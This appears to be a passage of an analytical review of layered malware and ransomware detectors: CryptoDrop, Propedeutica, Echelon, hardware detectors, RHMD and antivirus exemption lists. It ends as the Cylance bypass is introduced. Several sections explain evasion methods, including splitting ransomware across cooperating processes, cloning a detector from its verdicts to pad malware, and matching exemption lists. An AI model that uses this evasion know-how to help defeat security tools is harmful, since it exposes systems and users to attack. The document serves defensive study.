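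### Files lost while the system waits

Detection rates don't show whether a system kills malware in time. Rhode and colleagues therefore ran 22 samples of fast-acting ransomware for 30 seconds each, with and without the defence, and counted the damaged files.

| Defence | Benign processes spared in the test set | Ransomware samples detected | Files damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 19,997 |
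| Decision tree, rolling mean of two | 66.2% | 22 | 3 |
| Random forest, two alerts | 81.5% | 22 | 1,464 |
| Value model, four alerts | 95.0% | About a fifth | 15,432 |

The four-alert model failed to save most files because it never detected most of the ransomware. The forest is better evidence about delay, because it caught every sample and still lost about 67 files per sample. Without a defence, each sample damaged about 30 files a second on average, so 67 files is a little over two seconds of encryption, roughly the time two scores take if the system scores each process once a second.

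However, the decision tree also averaged two verdicts and lost only three files in total. Waiting for a second verdict doesn't always mean losing files, since the system may reach it before encryption begins. The researchers suggest that the forest was slower because it needed more features and computation. They didn't run a one-alert forest in the live test, so we don't know how many files were lost just by waiting for the second alert. The counts also vary between runs. With a fifth configuration, which detected only two samples, the ransomware damaged 20,578 files, slightly more than with no defence.

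Malware could also slow the system down. Collecting data, scoring and killing took less than 0.3 seconds on average with 65 processes, but some malware used so much memory that the monitor recorded nothing for tens of seconds. Such gaps affect a rule that needs several scores more than a rule that needs one.

In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ogut, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan had already analysed mathematically how long a defender should wait before acting on signals that a user of a computer system may be a hacker, given that hackers are rare. They derive the optimal waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions when each one affects the later choices. Because that policy is hard to implement, they also derive a simpler "myopic" one. In their simulations, the myopic policy did better than "m-strike" policies, which presumably act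 after a fixed number of signals, as an alert threshold does.

Their waiting times concern users and can't be applied directly to ransomware, but the same reasoning works for processes. Suppose that killing a benign program does as much harm as losing 100 files, and that waiting lets ransomware destroy 30 files if a second alert comes and 900 if it doesn't. With the forest, about 44% of benign processes and 5% of malicious ones that trigger one alert never trigger a second. If p is the probability that a process with one alert is malicious, waiting instead of killing at once prevents average harm equivalent to losing 44 × (1 − p) files, but loses an average of about 73 × p files to ransomware. Waiting is therefore better if p is below about 38%.

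With 10 malicious processes in a million, the probability p that a process is malicious is only about 0.003% after its first alert and 0.005% after its second. Under these assumptions, killing a process is worthwhile only when p is above 10%, so the system should not kill one after one or two alerts. Two alerts from this forest might justify examining the process more closely or taking an action that the product can undo.

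### CryptoDrop and its three signs of encryption

Repeated verdicts from one model share that model's weaknesses, so a ransomware detector might gain more by combining different signs of encryption. Scaife, Carter and colleagues, in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, describe CryptoDrop, a system from 2016 that monitors changes to a user's documents. It looks for three main signs:

- The type of a file changes, judging by the characteristic bytes that identify a PDF, for example.
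- The new contents bear no measurable resemblance to the old ones.
- The data that the process writes look more random than the data it reads. The measure is Shannon entropy, which runs from 0 to 8 for a sequence of bytes and is close to 8 for encrypted data. A difference of 0.1 between the weighted averages counts as suspicious.

Two secondary signs are deleting many files and reading many file types while writing only a few. Every sign adds points to the process's score. When the score reaches 200, CryptoDrop pauses the process's disk access and asks the user whether to let it continue.

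If a process shows all three main signs, CryptoDrop adds extra points and lowers the threshold for that process. Scaife and colleagues call this "union indication", although it is an AND rule in this report's terms. The rule speeds up the decision, and a process that avoids one of the signs can still reach 200 points from the others.

CryptoDrop detected all 492 ransomware samples in the test, with a median loss of 10 files out of 5,099 and a maximum of 33. The shortcut applied to 457 samples, and the ordinary score caught the other 35. Of those 35, 22 wrote the encrypted data to new files, so CryptoDrop couldn't compare the old and new contents. The other 13 reached the ordinary threshold before the similarity sign appeared. A strict AND rule would have missed the 22 and might have caught the 13 only after they had encrypted more files.

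The CTB-Locker ransomware family delayed agreement because it encrypts the smallest files first. CryptoDrop's similarity measure doesn't work on files under 512 bytes, so one of the three indicators was unavailable until the ransomware reached larger files, however clear the other two were. The median loss for this family was 29 files. When the researchers removed the small files and reran one sample, its loss fell from 29 files to 7.

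There is less evidence on false alarms. The researchers tried 30 common Windows programs, and only 7-Zip, which compresses files, reached the threshold. None showed all three main signs. The researchers explain this by multiplying the signs' false positive probabilities, which assumes that the signs are independent. But a legitimate encryption tool can change a file's type, contents and randomness at once, because it encrypts files just as ransomware does. And even if none of 30 programs triggers the shortcut, the true share of legitimate programs that would trigger it could be as high as about 10%.

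The score also depends on how long people use a program. Excel ended its test with 150 points, and the photo editor Adobe Lightroom had 107 after nearly an hour. In longer sessions, such programs might reach 200. Scaife and colleagues considered counting only recent activity, but warned that ransomware could adjust its pace to stay below the limit in any fixed period.

CryptoDrop can tolerate more false alarms than the system that kills processes, because a user who recognises the program can let it continue. A system can also reduce the harm from a mistake by making the damage done while it waits reversible. *ShieldFS* describes a research system for Windows that switches on a protective layer when it detects suspicious activity. While the layer is on, the system keeps the original data when a program writes to a file, so it can restore the files if the program turns out to be ransomware.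 This makes it safer to wait for more evidence, provided that the activity looks suspicious enough to switch on the layer.

### Ransomware divided among several processes

CryptoDrop and the process-killing system both keep a separate record for each process. *The Naked Sun* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ransomware could exploit this by dividing its work among several cooperating processes, so that each would look like an ordinary program.

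The researchers tried their prototype on three detectors. The first was ShieldFS's detector, which calls a process malicious only after three consecutive positive verdicts. It spaces these verdicts by the share of the computer's files the process has accessed, not by time, so slow ransomware can't escape just by waiting. The second was RWGuard, which labels a process malicious only if its three modules agree. One module classifies the process's behaviour, another examines how its files have changed, and the third decides whether the encryption is legitimate. The third detector was a commercial product whose internal workings the researchers didn't know.

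On recorded activity from real ransomware, ShieldFS's classifier had an accuracy of 98.6%, which fell to zero when the researchers divided the same activity among enough simulated processes. In a virtual machine with 33,625 files, the ransomware prototype encrypted every file, and none of the three detectors flagged any of its processes.

The design of the two academic systems made the result worse. RWGuard stops checking a process if its first module classifies it as benign, so the module that examines the files themselves never ran. ShieldFS has a second classifier that examines the activity of all processes together, which might reveal a divided attack, but it runs only when the first classifier's result for a process is uncertain. The first classifier labeled the cooperating processes benign with high confidence, so the second never ran.

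It is uncertain whether that classifier would have caught the attack, because it was trained on ransomware that used ordinary processes. The experiment was also limited because De Gaspari and colleagues had to rebuild ShieldFS's classifier from its published description, and they left out RWGuard's decoy files, which no legitimate program should alter. They also did not test whether ShieldFS could restore the files, but if its protective layer depends on the same detector, an attack that looks benign throughout may not trigger it.

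Waiting for more verdicts would not have helped against this attack, because a process that never triggers one alert will not trigger three in a row. The researchers also doubt that a more sophisticated classifier would be enough if it used the same features, because the malicious processes can have the same feature values as benign ones.

### Judging files or groups of processes

An obvious defence is to combine the evidence from cooperating processes before judging any of them, but it is hard to tell which processes are cooperating. De Gaspari and colleagues suggest tracking communication between processes, but programs have many legitimate ways to exchange data, and malware can use hidden ones. They also suggest looking for similar behaviour on several machines in the same network, since ransomware often infects more than one.

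Grouping a process with its children is easier, because the operating system records which process started which. Rhode and colleagues tried averaging the verdicts over such a group. When the random forest killed after a single alert, averaging raised the share of benign processes spared from 67.2% to 67.7%. They think the gain was negligible because few of their samples had more than one process running at a time, so the test is weak evidence about malware that deliberately divides its work among several processes.

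*Minerva* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2023) bases detection on the activity affecting each file instead of the behaviour of each process. A file ends up encrypted no matter how many processes the ransomware uses to encrypt it. Several of the researchers behind the divided ransomware also worked on *Minerva*.

*Rhea* (2026) also works with files, but examines their contents from the cloud. It first looks for blocks of data with suspicious statistics, then groups them by file and checks whether each file still follows the rules of its format. A valid compressed image, for example, can contain data that look random. The format check removed all the false alarms from the first step, and the combined method classified every file correctly. Adding a second kind of evidence in this way is promising, but the test used only one file in each of ten formats, about 16 megabytes in total.

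*DEFEAT* (Ahmed, Kim and colleagues, 2026) groups events that concern the same document, even if they involve several files or processes. This matters because 44% of the ransomware families in the study use more than one file to encrypt a document. Each group becomes a small graph that shows which types of event follow one another. The system then clusters similar graphs, and an analyst labels the clusters.

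Ahmed and colleagues designed their system partly to avoid the delay of accumulating evidence. Detectors that look for an unusual number of file operations must let ransomware encrypt several files before they can identify it, and ransomware that works slowly may never reach their threshold. Ahmed and colleagues argue that their system can recognise an attack as soon as it has encrypted the first file. So far, though, the system records events while programs run but analyses the stored logs only afterwards, so the version tested could identify ransomware but not stop it.

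The reported accuracy is 99.2%, compared with about 92% for three older detectors, including RWGuard. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's text and data table disagree. An initial filter keeps only groups in which a program writes to a file and also reads, renames or deletes one. According to the text, the filter keeps 99.97% of the ransomware groups, but the table shows it keeping 19,988 of 505,203, or about 4%.

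The false positive rate of 0.53% also depends heavily on this filter, which clears 50,092 of the 51,048 benign groups before the clustering begins. Of the 956 that remain, the clustering labels 272 as malicious, a false positive rate of 28%. By these counts, the filter is responsible for nearly all of the reduction in false alarms, although Ahmed and colleagues credit most of it to the later stage. Because the system treats any group the filter removes as benign, its security depends on whether ransomware can avoid the combinations of events that the filter keeps.

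To test deliberate evasion, the researchers added and reordered events in the records of 86 ransomware samples. The system still assigned about 94% of the resulting graphs to malicious clusters. The test didn't include ransomware that divides its work among processes, so it doesn't show whether grouping events by document defeats that attack.

In this test, the system flagged a sample if most of its graphs fell into malicious clusters. This majority vote has a weakness similar to that of averaging a process's whole history, because enough harmless activity can outvote the malicious part. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could dilute the evidence within a group of events or spread it over a long period. They propose adding other sources, such as network traffic and the record of which process started which, and expect that attackers would then have to manipulate every source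 at once. Attackers would have to do so only if the system combined the sources with something like an OR rule.

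## A fast detector that decides what a slow detector sees

To save computation, many designs run a fast detector on every process and use its score to decide which processes a slower detector examines. How much malware this misses depends on whether the fast detector can clear a process on its own, and whether attackers have learned to make it do so.

### Propedeutica and its borderline scores

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Fast and Slow*, describe Propedeutica, a research detector for Windows. They named it after the medical practice of trying cheap, general examinations before expensive, specialised ones. It works in five steps:

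1. A driver records each process's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to read a file or open a network connection, for example.
2. Another module divides the calls into overlapping windows of 100, with a new window starting every 50 calls.
3. A random forest estimates the probability that the process is malicious from how often each pair of consecutive calls occurs in the window.
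4. If the estimate is below 30%, the process carries on under the forest's monitoring. If it is above 70%, Propedeutica kills the process.
5. If the estimate lies in between, the process keeps running while a neural network called DeepMalware examines it. Propedeutica then either kills the process or returns it to the forest.

The network uses the order of the calls as well as their frequency, along with a summary of the calls made by all processes on the machine. It takes about 1.4 seconds per window on an ordinary processor, while the forest takes about 0.009 seconds.

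Sun and colleagues collected traces from 9,115 malicious and 1,338 benign programs and used half for training and half for testing. They tried four uncertainty bands.

| Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate | Share passed to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 17.35% | 95.44% | None |
| Neural network alone | 7.76% | 97.43% | All |
| Band of 40–60% | 9.92% | 97.37% | 34.96% |
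| Band of 30–70% | 8.75% | 97.43% | 41.45% |
| Band of 20–80% | 8.21% | 97.43% | 48.32% |
| Band of 10–90% | 8.00% | 97.43% | 55.95% |

With the 30–70% band, the pipeline has half the forest's false positive rate and the same detection rate as the network, though the network examines only about two-fifths of the samples. An AND rule, in which the network only confirmed the forest's alarms, could not have matched the network's detection rate, because it could detect no more than the forest's 95.44%. With the band, the network also examines samples that score between 30% and 50%, which the forest alone would presumably label benign, so it can correct the forest's misses as well as its false alarms.

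A false positive rate of 8.75% is still far too high for a system that kills processes. In the earlier example of a million launches a day, 10 of them malicious, the system would kill about 87,500 benign processes even if it gave only one verdict per process. Propedeutica gives many. Sun and colleagues observe that a program can make 1,000 system calls in a second, which would produce about 20 windows. If errors were independent between windows, a benign program running at that rate would have an 84% chance of being killed within the first second. Errors probably cluster in certain programs, so the true figure should be lower, but Rhode and colleagues had the same problem with killing at the first alert.

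Longer windows reduced false alarms more than the second stage did. With windows of 500 calls, the forest alone had a false positive rate of 2.65% and a detection rate of 90.54%, and the network alone had rates of 2.43% and 96.50%. Sun and colleagues still chose short windows for the pipeline because DeepMalware takes one to two seconds to fill and analyse a long window, and they had seen malware infect a system in that time.

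The reported speed is hard to reconcile with the other figures. With the 30–70% band, the average detection time on an ordinary processor is 0.088 seconds. But if 41.45% of windows went to a network that takes 1.41 seconds, the average would be about 0.59 seconds. The percentage may count programs with at least one borderline window, while the time is an average over all windows. Either way, the average is a poor guide to the delay for borderline processes, which keep running while the network analyzes them.

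### Why so few detections are lost

Propedeutica flags a malicious sample if the forest's score s is above 70%, or if s is in the band and the network flags the sample too. Its detection rate is therefore

d = P(s > 70% | malicious) + P(30% ≤ s ≤ 70% and the network flags | malicious)

The pipeline misses malware that scores below 30% but that the network would have caught, and it catches malware that scores above 70% but that the network would have missed. Its detection rate matches that of running the network on everything to two decimal places, so it gains about as many detections as it loses, and both numbers may be close to zero.

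The pipeline misses 2.57% of malicious samples in total, so at most 2.57% can have received a forest score below 30%. The forest alone misses 4.56%. If it uses the usual threshold of 50%, at least 1.99% of malicious samples must have scored between 30% and 50%, where the network could catch them.

The share of malware scoring below 30% comes from samples whose developers had no reason to care about the forest's score. A financial institution had found these threats in its employees' email and internet traffic between 2014 and 2018. An adaptive attacker would try to produce malware that scores below 30%, and this share doesn't measure how difficult that is. Sun and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model. They aim to stop the most common malware, and assume that a well-motivated attacker who targets an organisation will eventually get in.

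Propedeutica detected all seven samples of malware from advanced, persistent attacks that it was tested on, six of them after the forest had passed them to the network. Its false positive rate was about 10%. The forest alone detected only one of the seven and had a false positive rate of 52.5%. This suggests that the band helps with malware that is harder to recognise, but there were only seven samples, and none was designed to evade this forest.

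Sun and colleagues argue that attacking Propedeutica would be difficult, since malware would have to act through a normal-looking sequence of system calls. It would also have to score below 30% in every window. They leave testing this to future work. The divided ransomware in the previous section is a reason to doubt their argument, because its behaviour looked so normal that ShieldFS's first classifier never triggered the second. DeepMalware might detect cooperating processes, since its input covers the whole machine, but it runs only when the forest's score is borderline, and the forest's input seems to describe only a single process's calls.

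### Malware that the slow detector never receives

Because the slow detector never receives malware that the fast one misses, as Rhode and colleagues warn, Propedeutica's detection rate has a ceiling:

d ≤ 1 − P(s < 30% | malicious)

This expression does not include the network, so improving the network does not help detect malware that the forest scores below 30%. If attackers learn to keep half of their malware below that score, the pipeline detects at most the other half, even with a perfect network in place of DeepMalware.

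Sending a wider band of scores to the slow detector raises the ceiling on detection, but the slow detector then has to examine more files. The ceiling rises because malware has to look more harmless to the fast detector to escape examination. It disappears only if the fast detector can't clear any files.

Rhode and colleagues also cite a problem that Sun and colleagues found in their own design. If the forest gives a benign process a borderline score, the network clears it, and the next window gets another borderline score, the process may move between the two models for as long as it runs. This loses the computation that the band was meant to save. It also repeatedly exposes the process to the network's false positives, so a program that the network correctly clears ten times may be killed on the eleventh.

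Sun and colleagues plan to combine the network's previous verdict with the forest's next score. This would probably stop most loops, but if a benign verdict from the network makes later examinations less likely, malware can behave harmlessly until it receives one. Letting the verdict expire would limit this risk, though the loop would then return at a slower pace.

According to Rhode and colleagues, Sun's group also tried restricting borderline processes during the deeper analysis, but the resulting delays affected benign software more than malware. This is unsurprising when nearly all processes are benign and many have borderline scores, but it rules out an easy way to make the wait for the network safer.

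### Echelon examines the files that its first tier calls benign

*Echelon* (Durai Raju and Wang, 2021) reverses the purpose of the second stage. It classifies Windows program files without running them, using two tiers that are both neural networks reading a file's raw bytes. The first tier's malicious verdicts are final, and the second tier re-examines the files that the first labels benign. Echelon therefore follows the OR rule, and malware has to fool both tiers.

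False alarms usually add up under the OR rule. Durai Raju and Wang control this by limiting the whole system's false positive rate to 0.1%. They first set the threshold of the first tier, an existing network called MalConv, so that it meets the limit on validation files. They then train the second tier only on files that the first labelled benign, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the combined false positive rate of both tiers within the limit.

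The second tier reads only part of each file, in order to find malware while adding almost no false alarms. A Windows program consists of sections for its code, data, icons and so on. Durai Raju and Wang trace the first network's strongest responses back to the sections that caused them. They keep the sections that cause strong responses much more often in missed malware than in benign files, or the reverse. In the best version, the second tier receives only the blocks of bytes that caused these responses, along with the names of their sections.

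| Data set | First tier alone: detection rate | First tier alone: false positive rate | Both tiers: detection rate | Both tiers: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204,547 files, half malicious | 89.03% | 0.08% | 93.97% | 0.09% |
| 132,406 files, 39% malicious | 86.55% | 0.09% | 91.41% | 0.09% |

On the larger set, the second tier caught an average of 1,010 of the 2,244 malicious test files that the first had missed, and added about two false alarms among 20,455 benign files. When the second tier used all the sections instead of only the chosen ones, it detected slightly less malware, and the overall false positive rate rose more than thirtyfold, to 2.87%. Adding a second network under the OR rule would therefore not have been worthwhile without the choice of sections.

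Durai Raju and Wang promise fewer false alarms in their paper's subtitle. Their design reduces the number of false alarms for a given detection rate, but the second tier can only add to the total. They could instead have loosened the first tier's threshold to catch more malware, but with a single threshold that normally means more false alarms.

False positive rates may be higher on ordinary computers than in the experiments. All the benign files came from fresh installations of Windows, so the test probably contained few of the third-party installers and specialist tools that detectors often mistake for malware. The experiments also used ordinary malware from public collections. Both tiers use similar neural networks to read bytes from the same file, so one change to a file might fool both.

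The second tier also adds computation, because it has to examine nearly every file when malware is rare. In a supplement, Durai Raju and Wang therefore suggest a "boosting bound", a lower threshold equal to the lowest score of any malware in the validation set. Echelon would clear files below the bound without running the second tier. They introduce the bound so that the second tier trains faster and on more balanced data. It also gives Echelon two thresholds, like Propedeutica. By definition, the bound clears none of the malware in the validation set, but new malware can score lower, especially if its developers know that a bound exists.

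### Detectors built into the processor

The fast detector can also be part of the processor. In *Malware-aware processors*, Ozsoy, Donovick and colleagues (2015) point out that thorough software detectors are too demanding to run constantly. Computers run them selectively and infrequently, so malware that is active only now and then can escape. They propose a small hardware classifier that monitors every program all the time and helps the system decide where to apply the software detector.

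The classifier uses simple measurements, such as which types of instruction a program executes and how far apart its memory accesses are. Rhode and colleagues report that it detected 94% of malware with a false positive rate of 7%, using stretches of 10,000 instructions. That false positive rate is far too high for a final verdict, but the classifier could be valuable for choosing what to scan. If 10 of a million program launches were malicious, it would select about 70,000 launches, including 9.4 of the malicious ones on average, so the scanner would have 93% fewer launches to check.

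What happens to the other 0.6 depends on how the system uses the selection. Ozsoy and colleagues write that the hardware "helps the system prioritize" the software. If the scanner only examines suspicious programs first, it may still reach the others later, and a miss by the hardware only causes a delay. If the scanner never examines unflagged programs, the hardware has a benign exit and its misses are permanent. A later grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes this stricter design, in which the software can focus its resources "only on suspected malware". CPS-VO's *Practical Hardware Assisted Always On Malware Detection* describes the hardware as "backed up by a more accurate software detector". The software can correct the hardware's false alarms, but it can catch the hardware's misses only if it also examines some programs that the hardware has cleared.

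### Learning the detector from its verdicts

Two years later, members of the same group tested whether malware could evade such a first stage (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017, *RHMD*). They used 3,000 malicious and 554 benign Windows programs. They assumed that the attacker has a machine with a similar detector and can observe its verdicts, but doesn't know which measurements the detector uses or how it was trained.

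The researchers ran their own programs through the detector, recorded its verdicts and trained a second model to reproduce them. The copy disagreed with the original less than 1% of the time when the original used logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the measurements. The researchers could also discover what the original measured, and over how many instructions, by trying different settings for the copy. They then used the copy to decide how to pad malware with instructions that don't change what it does.

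Most of the padded malware evaded logistic regression while running only about 10% slower. A small neural network was harder to evade, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Randomly chosen padding didn't help, which shows that the attacker needed the copy.

Retraining the detectors on evasive malware helped only for a while. Logistic regression caught more of the evasive malware but missed more ordinary malware. The neural network learned to catch both, but the researchers then copied the retrained network and evaded it. After seven rounds of retraining and evasion, training failed because the network could no longer separate malware from benign programs. Either the measurements didn't contain enough information or the network was too simple to use it. Repeated evasion also hurt the attacker, because the malware became slower with each round.

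*HMD-Hardener* reports more encouraging results from retraining. An attack reduced the accuracy of a detector that used hardware counters from 82% to 18.1%, and adding adversarial examples to the training data raised it back to 81.2%. The seven rounds suggest that the important test is a fresh attack on the hardened detector.

### Choosing a detector at random

Khasawneh and colleagues responded by replacing the fixed detector with a pool of detectors that take different measurements or take them over different periods. Their design, RHMD ("resilient hardware malware detector"), picks one at random for each period. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) had already suggested secret randomness as a defence against malware that imitates normal behaviour.

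Randomness makes copying harder because the same program can receive different verdicts. Suppose that the system picks between two detectors with equal probability, and that they disagree about a share Δ of programs. A copy can predict every verdict on which they agree. When they disagree, any prediction is wrong half the time, so even the best possible copy is wrong about

Δ / 2

of the verdicts. With the pool of six detectors, Khasawneh and colleagues measured an error of around 25%. Malware that they designed with the help of such copies could no longer hide reliably, and larger, more varied pools resisted evasion better. In a test version of a processor, three detectors increased the chip area by 1.72% and the power consumption by 0.78%.

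The formula also shows why randomness can't protect accurate detectors much. Two detectors can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so Δ is at most the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong about 1% of programs, the best copy is wrong about 1% at most, hardly worse than a copy of a fixed detector. If the error rates are 10% and 20%, the best copy is wrong about 15% at most. (Khasawneh and colleagues give a range of 15% to 40% for this example, but an attacker who simply copies one of the two detectors would never do worse than 15%.)

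A designer who wants the protection of choosing detectors at random therefore has to accept weaker detectors. When there is no attacker, a random choice is exactly as accurate as the average detector in the pool, and less accurate than the best one. Khasawneh and colleagues recover some accuracy by averaging the verdicts over many periods.

That averaging also affects security. Malware that fools five of six detectors but always triggers the last has a five-in-six chance in each period of being checked by a detector it can fool. If the system acts on a single alert, the malware has a 16% chance of surviving ten periods and a 1% chance of surviving 25, and a period of 10,000 instructions takes a modern processor only microseconds. Over time the random choice then works like an OR rule, so malware has to fool every detector and false alarms accumulate. If the system instead averages its verdicts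 and acts on a majority, the malware escapes, because only about a sixth of the verdicts are malicious. Over enough periods, the average also becomes predictable, and an attacker may be able to learn it.

Choosing detectors at random makes it harder for an attacker to find out what to evade, but doesn't guarantee that evasion will fail. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows every detector in the pool can evade them all, although the malware then runs much more slowly. They suggest changing the pool by drawing it from a larger set of detectors. They also exclude malware whose developers don't mind it running extremely slowly, because it can hide a little malicious work in a great deal of normal activity, which would also defeat other detectors that look for unusual behaviour.

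*Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) keeps the randomness but uses a single detector, running its circuits at a lower voltage so that they make random errors. It therefore needs less storage and power than RHMD. The comparison used an RHMD with only two detectors, the version that needs the least storage and power but is also the easiest to copy. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) summarizes another approach, which keeps the pool of detectors and calculates how often to use each one. It treats the choice as a game in which the defender commits to the probabilities and the attacker responds.

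### What performance counters can measure

All of this assumes that the hardware produces useful evidence. Many of these detectors rely on performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as executed instructions or failed attempts to find data in the fast cache memory. Engineers added them to help developers find slow code, and there are several reasons to doubt how well they identify malware.

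*HPCCFA* (2026) distinguishes counters that give the same value whenever the same code runs, such as the number of completed instructions, from those that vary between runs, such as cache misses. A detector that depends on counters that vary may give different verdicts on the same program, even without an attacker.

Another problem is telling which program produced the counts, because the counters give a total for the processor, which usually runs many programs at once. A public review (2015) of a paper by Khasawneh, Ozsoy and colleagues said it was unclear how easily a hardware detector could separate the programs, and that why such low-level measurements work at all was an open question. Rhode and colleagues say hardware detectors are also less portable than software ones, because the same operating system runs on many different processors.

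The laboratory results may also overstate how well the method works. The RHMD experiments recorded instructions with a software tool in a virtual machine, which avoids the noise and gaps of real counters. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a practical processor can sample only two to four counters at once. It cites two groups that question how much of the reported accuracy survives realistic evaluation, one of them in a 2018 paper on detection with counters that has "Myth or Fact?" in its title. It also cites a 2022 paper whose title includes the claim that such detectors "actually work". The dispute seems unresolved.

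### Hardware stages in 2026

Recent work uses counters more cautiously, as a reason to collect better evidence. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues, 2026) combines them with processor tracing, which records a chosen program's execution in detail but is too demanding to run all the time.

Their pipeline first examines a program's file and monitors only suspicious programs at run time. It traces each suspicious program in detail for the first half-second. If the trace looks harmless, the system switches to counters, and it returns to tracing if the estimated risk is high, rises suddenly or is very uncertain. Uncertainty is greatest when the estimate is near 50%, so the last condition is another form of Propedeutica's band. The researchers gave the monitored program its own processor core to deal with the attribution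 problem, which a busy computer could not do for every program.

They compared three kinds of run-time monitoring on deliberately disguised ransomware.

| Monitoring | Accuracy | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Counters only | 70.8% | 6.0 seconds |
| Counters, with tracing when needed | 88.3% | 4.2 seconds |
| Tracing only | 89.6% | 2.8 seconds |

Counters alone were poor evidence, but good enough for deciding when to trace. The combination was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than constant tracing and 1.4 seconds slower. At the rate in Rhode and colleagues' test, 30 files a second, ransomware would damage about 125 files in 4.2 seconds, so Aboelmagd and colleagues also keep backups of recently changed files. They restore these even when tracing fails to confirm an alarm from the counters. This is a sensible use of disagreement, because restoring the files does little harm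 if the alarm was false.

The file examination is now the stage that can clear a program as benign, though, and when it does, the system never turns on the counters or the tracing. Aboelmagd and colleagues trained this stage on disguised ransomware to make it less likely to clear ransomware, but they tested the system with the same general types of disguise. An attacker who finds a different type that fools the file examination avoids both the counters and the tracing.

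Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues consider a first stage whose circuits are faulty because of age, a manufacturing defect or deliberate interference. They assume that flagged programs get a software check, so a false alarm only causes a delay, while a miss is a security failure. In simulations of a decision tree that uses four counters, the worst single fault reduced the detection rate from 97.0% to 36.9%. About half of the possible faults barely changed the detection rate or the false positive rate, so an operator who watched only those rates wouldn't notice them.

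An equal vote among ten detectors protected against nearly all of these faults, because one broken detector can rarely change a majority. In 26 of 27 comparisons, voting reduced the share of single faults that lowered detection by at least five percentage points, and with four counters it reduced that share to zero. Under the AND rule, a single detector stuck on "benign" would clear every program, whatever the other nine found.

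## Exemption lists in commercial antivirus: the 2019 Cylance bypass

Antivirus products often have a list of trusted programs, which they leave alone even if a detector classifies them as malicious. The list works like a second detector that labels everything malicious except the programs on it. A product with such a list therefore follows the AND rule even if it has only one detector. It flags a file only if the detector classifies it as malicious and no exemption applies.

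Suppose the list covers a share x of the model's false alarms and a share y of the malware that the model would otherwise flag. Then

f(with list) = f(model) × (1 − x)

d(with list) = d(model) × (1 − y)

In the earlier example of a million launches a day, detector A alone raised 10,000 false alarms and caught 9.5 malicious processes. If a few popular programs cause 80% of those false alarms, exempting those programs leaves 2,000. A stricter threshold would catch fewer malicious processes, but with exemptions A still catches 9.5, as long as no malware matches the exemption list.

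On its own, the list would be a very poor detector, with a false positive rate of 95% if the listed programs make up 5% of benign launches. Adding a detector with that rate and errors independent of A's would remove only 5% of A's false alarms. The list removes 80% because the vendor chose its entries from A's false alarms.

Attackers can alter their malware to match the exemption list. If they can do this with every sample, the product detects none of them, however good its model is. Tests on ordinary malware won't reveal this weakness.

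### Why vendors and customers exempt programs

Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, a 2021 white paper, warns that even one false positive in a million benign files can have serious consequences. Software companies keep releasing programs unlike any in the training data. Kaspersky therefore wants to be able to correct false alarms without retraining the whole model, and an exemption is one of the simplest ways to do that.

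Kaspersky's own scanner clears some files because of what they resemble. It first calculates a similarity hash, a short code that similar files tend to share. What it does next depends on the known files with the same code:

- If they are all malicious, it flags the new file.
- If they are all benign, it doesn't scan the file any deeper.
- If they are mixed, it usually runs a classifier trained for that group, using features that take more computation.

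The "all benign" case is a benign exit. Some mixed groups contain so many popular benign files that Kaspersky considers the risk of false alarms too high. It trains no classifier for these groups and relies on other detection technologies instead. This effectively exempts files that resemble popular software from one detector.

Customers add exemptions too. Microsoft lists false positives, slow computers and conflicts with other antivirus products as reasons, but advises customers to use exclusions only as a last resort and to review them periodically. It also publishes the order in which Defender for Endpoint, its product for organisations, resolves conflicts between policies about a file:

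1. Block the file if the organisation's application control policy doesn't allow it.
2. Allow it if an antivirus exclusion covers it.
3. Block it or warn the user if an administrator has made an entry (an "indicator") to that effect.
4. Block it if SmartScreen, a reputation check, blocks it.
5. Allow it if an administrator has made an "allow" indicator for it.
6. Block it if the antivirus software or certain other protections block it.
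7. Otherwise, allow it.

Antivirus verdicts come sixth, so an exclusion or an "allow" indicator overrules them. By this order, an exclusion also overrules an administrator's instruction to block the same file. (In one of Microsoft's examples, a file that application control permits but an indicator blocks is allowed, although step 3 should block it.) According to Microsoft's *Create indicators*, the system that automatically investigates alerts also ignores a "bad" verdict on an allowed file.

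### What the published descriptions leave out

Vendors can also build exemptions into their own part of the pipeline, where customers don't see them. Microsoft Defender first runs light models and rules on the computer. If the results are unclear, it sends a description of the file to the company's servers. If the description isn't enough, the servers can request the file itself and run it in a sandbox.

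Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) follows one file through this pipeline. A model on a customer's computer flagged the file as suspicious, and at least nine of about 30 models on the servers then classified it as malware. Before deciding, the servers combine the models' verdicts with reputation data and "allow-list rules". Microsoft doesn't explain whether one of those rules could have overridden the malware verdicts.

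It is also unclear what triggers the second stage. In the 2018 account, the computer queries the servers when its own model gives a file a high probability of being malicious, which suggests an AND rule. The current documentation says the query follows an unclear verdict, which suggests an uncertainty band. It adds that other things can prompt a query, such as the mark Windows puts on downloaded files. If every download prompted a query, a low score from the local model would be much less useful to an attacker.

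Microsoft lists 16 detection engines, eight on the computer and eight on its servers, but gives no thresholds or error rates and doesn't mention exemptions. Kaspersky's *How AI helps to protect endpoints* says the company uses neural networks too large for customers' machines both to find malware and to prevent false positives, but doesn't say whether these networks can overrule another detector's alarm. These documents also don't say how many files each stage clears, or how much malware is among them. A customer can't tell from them how close either product is to an AND rule.

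### How Skylight Cyber got past Cylance's model

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, reverse-engineered CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied unusually heavily on machine learning. BlackBerry had recently bought Cylance, the company that made it. The product scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign).

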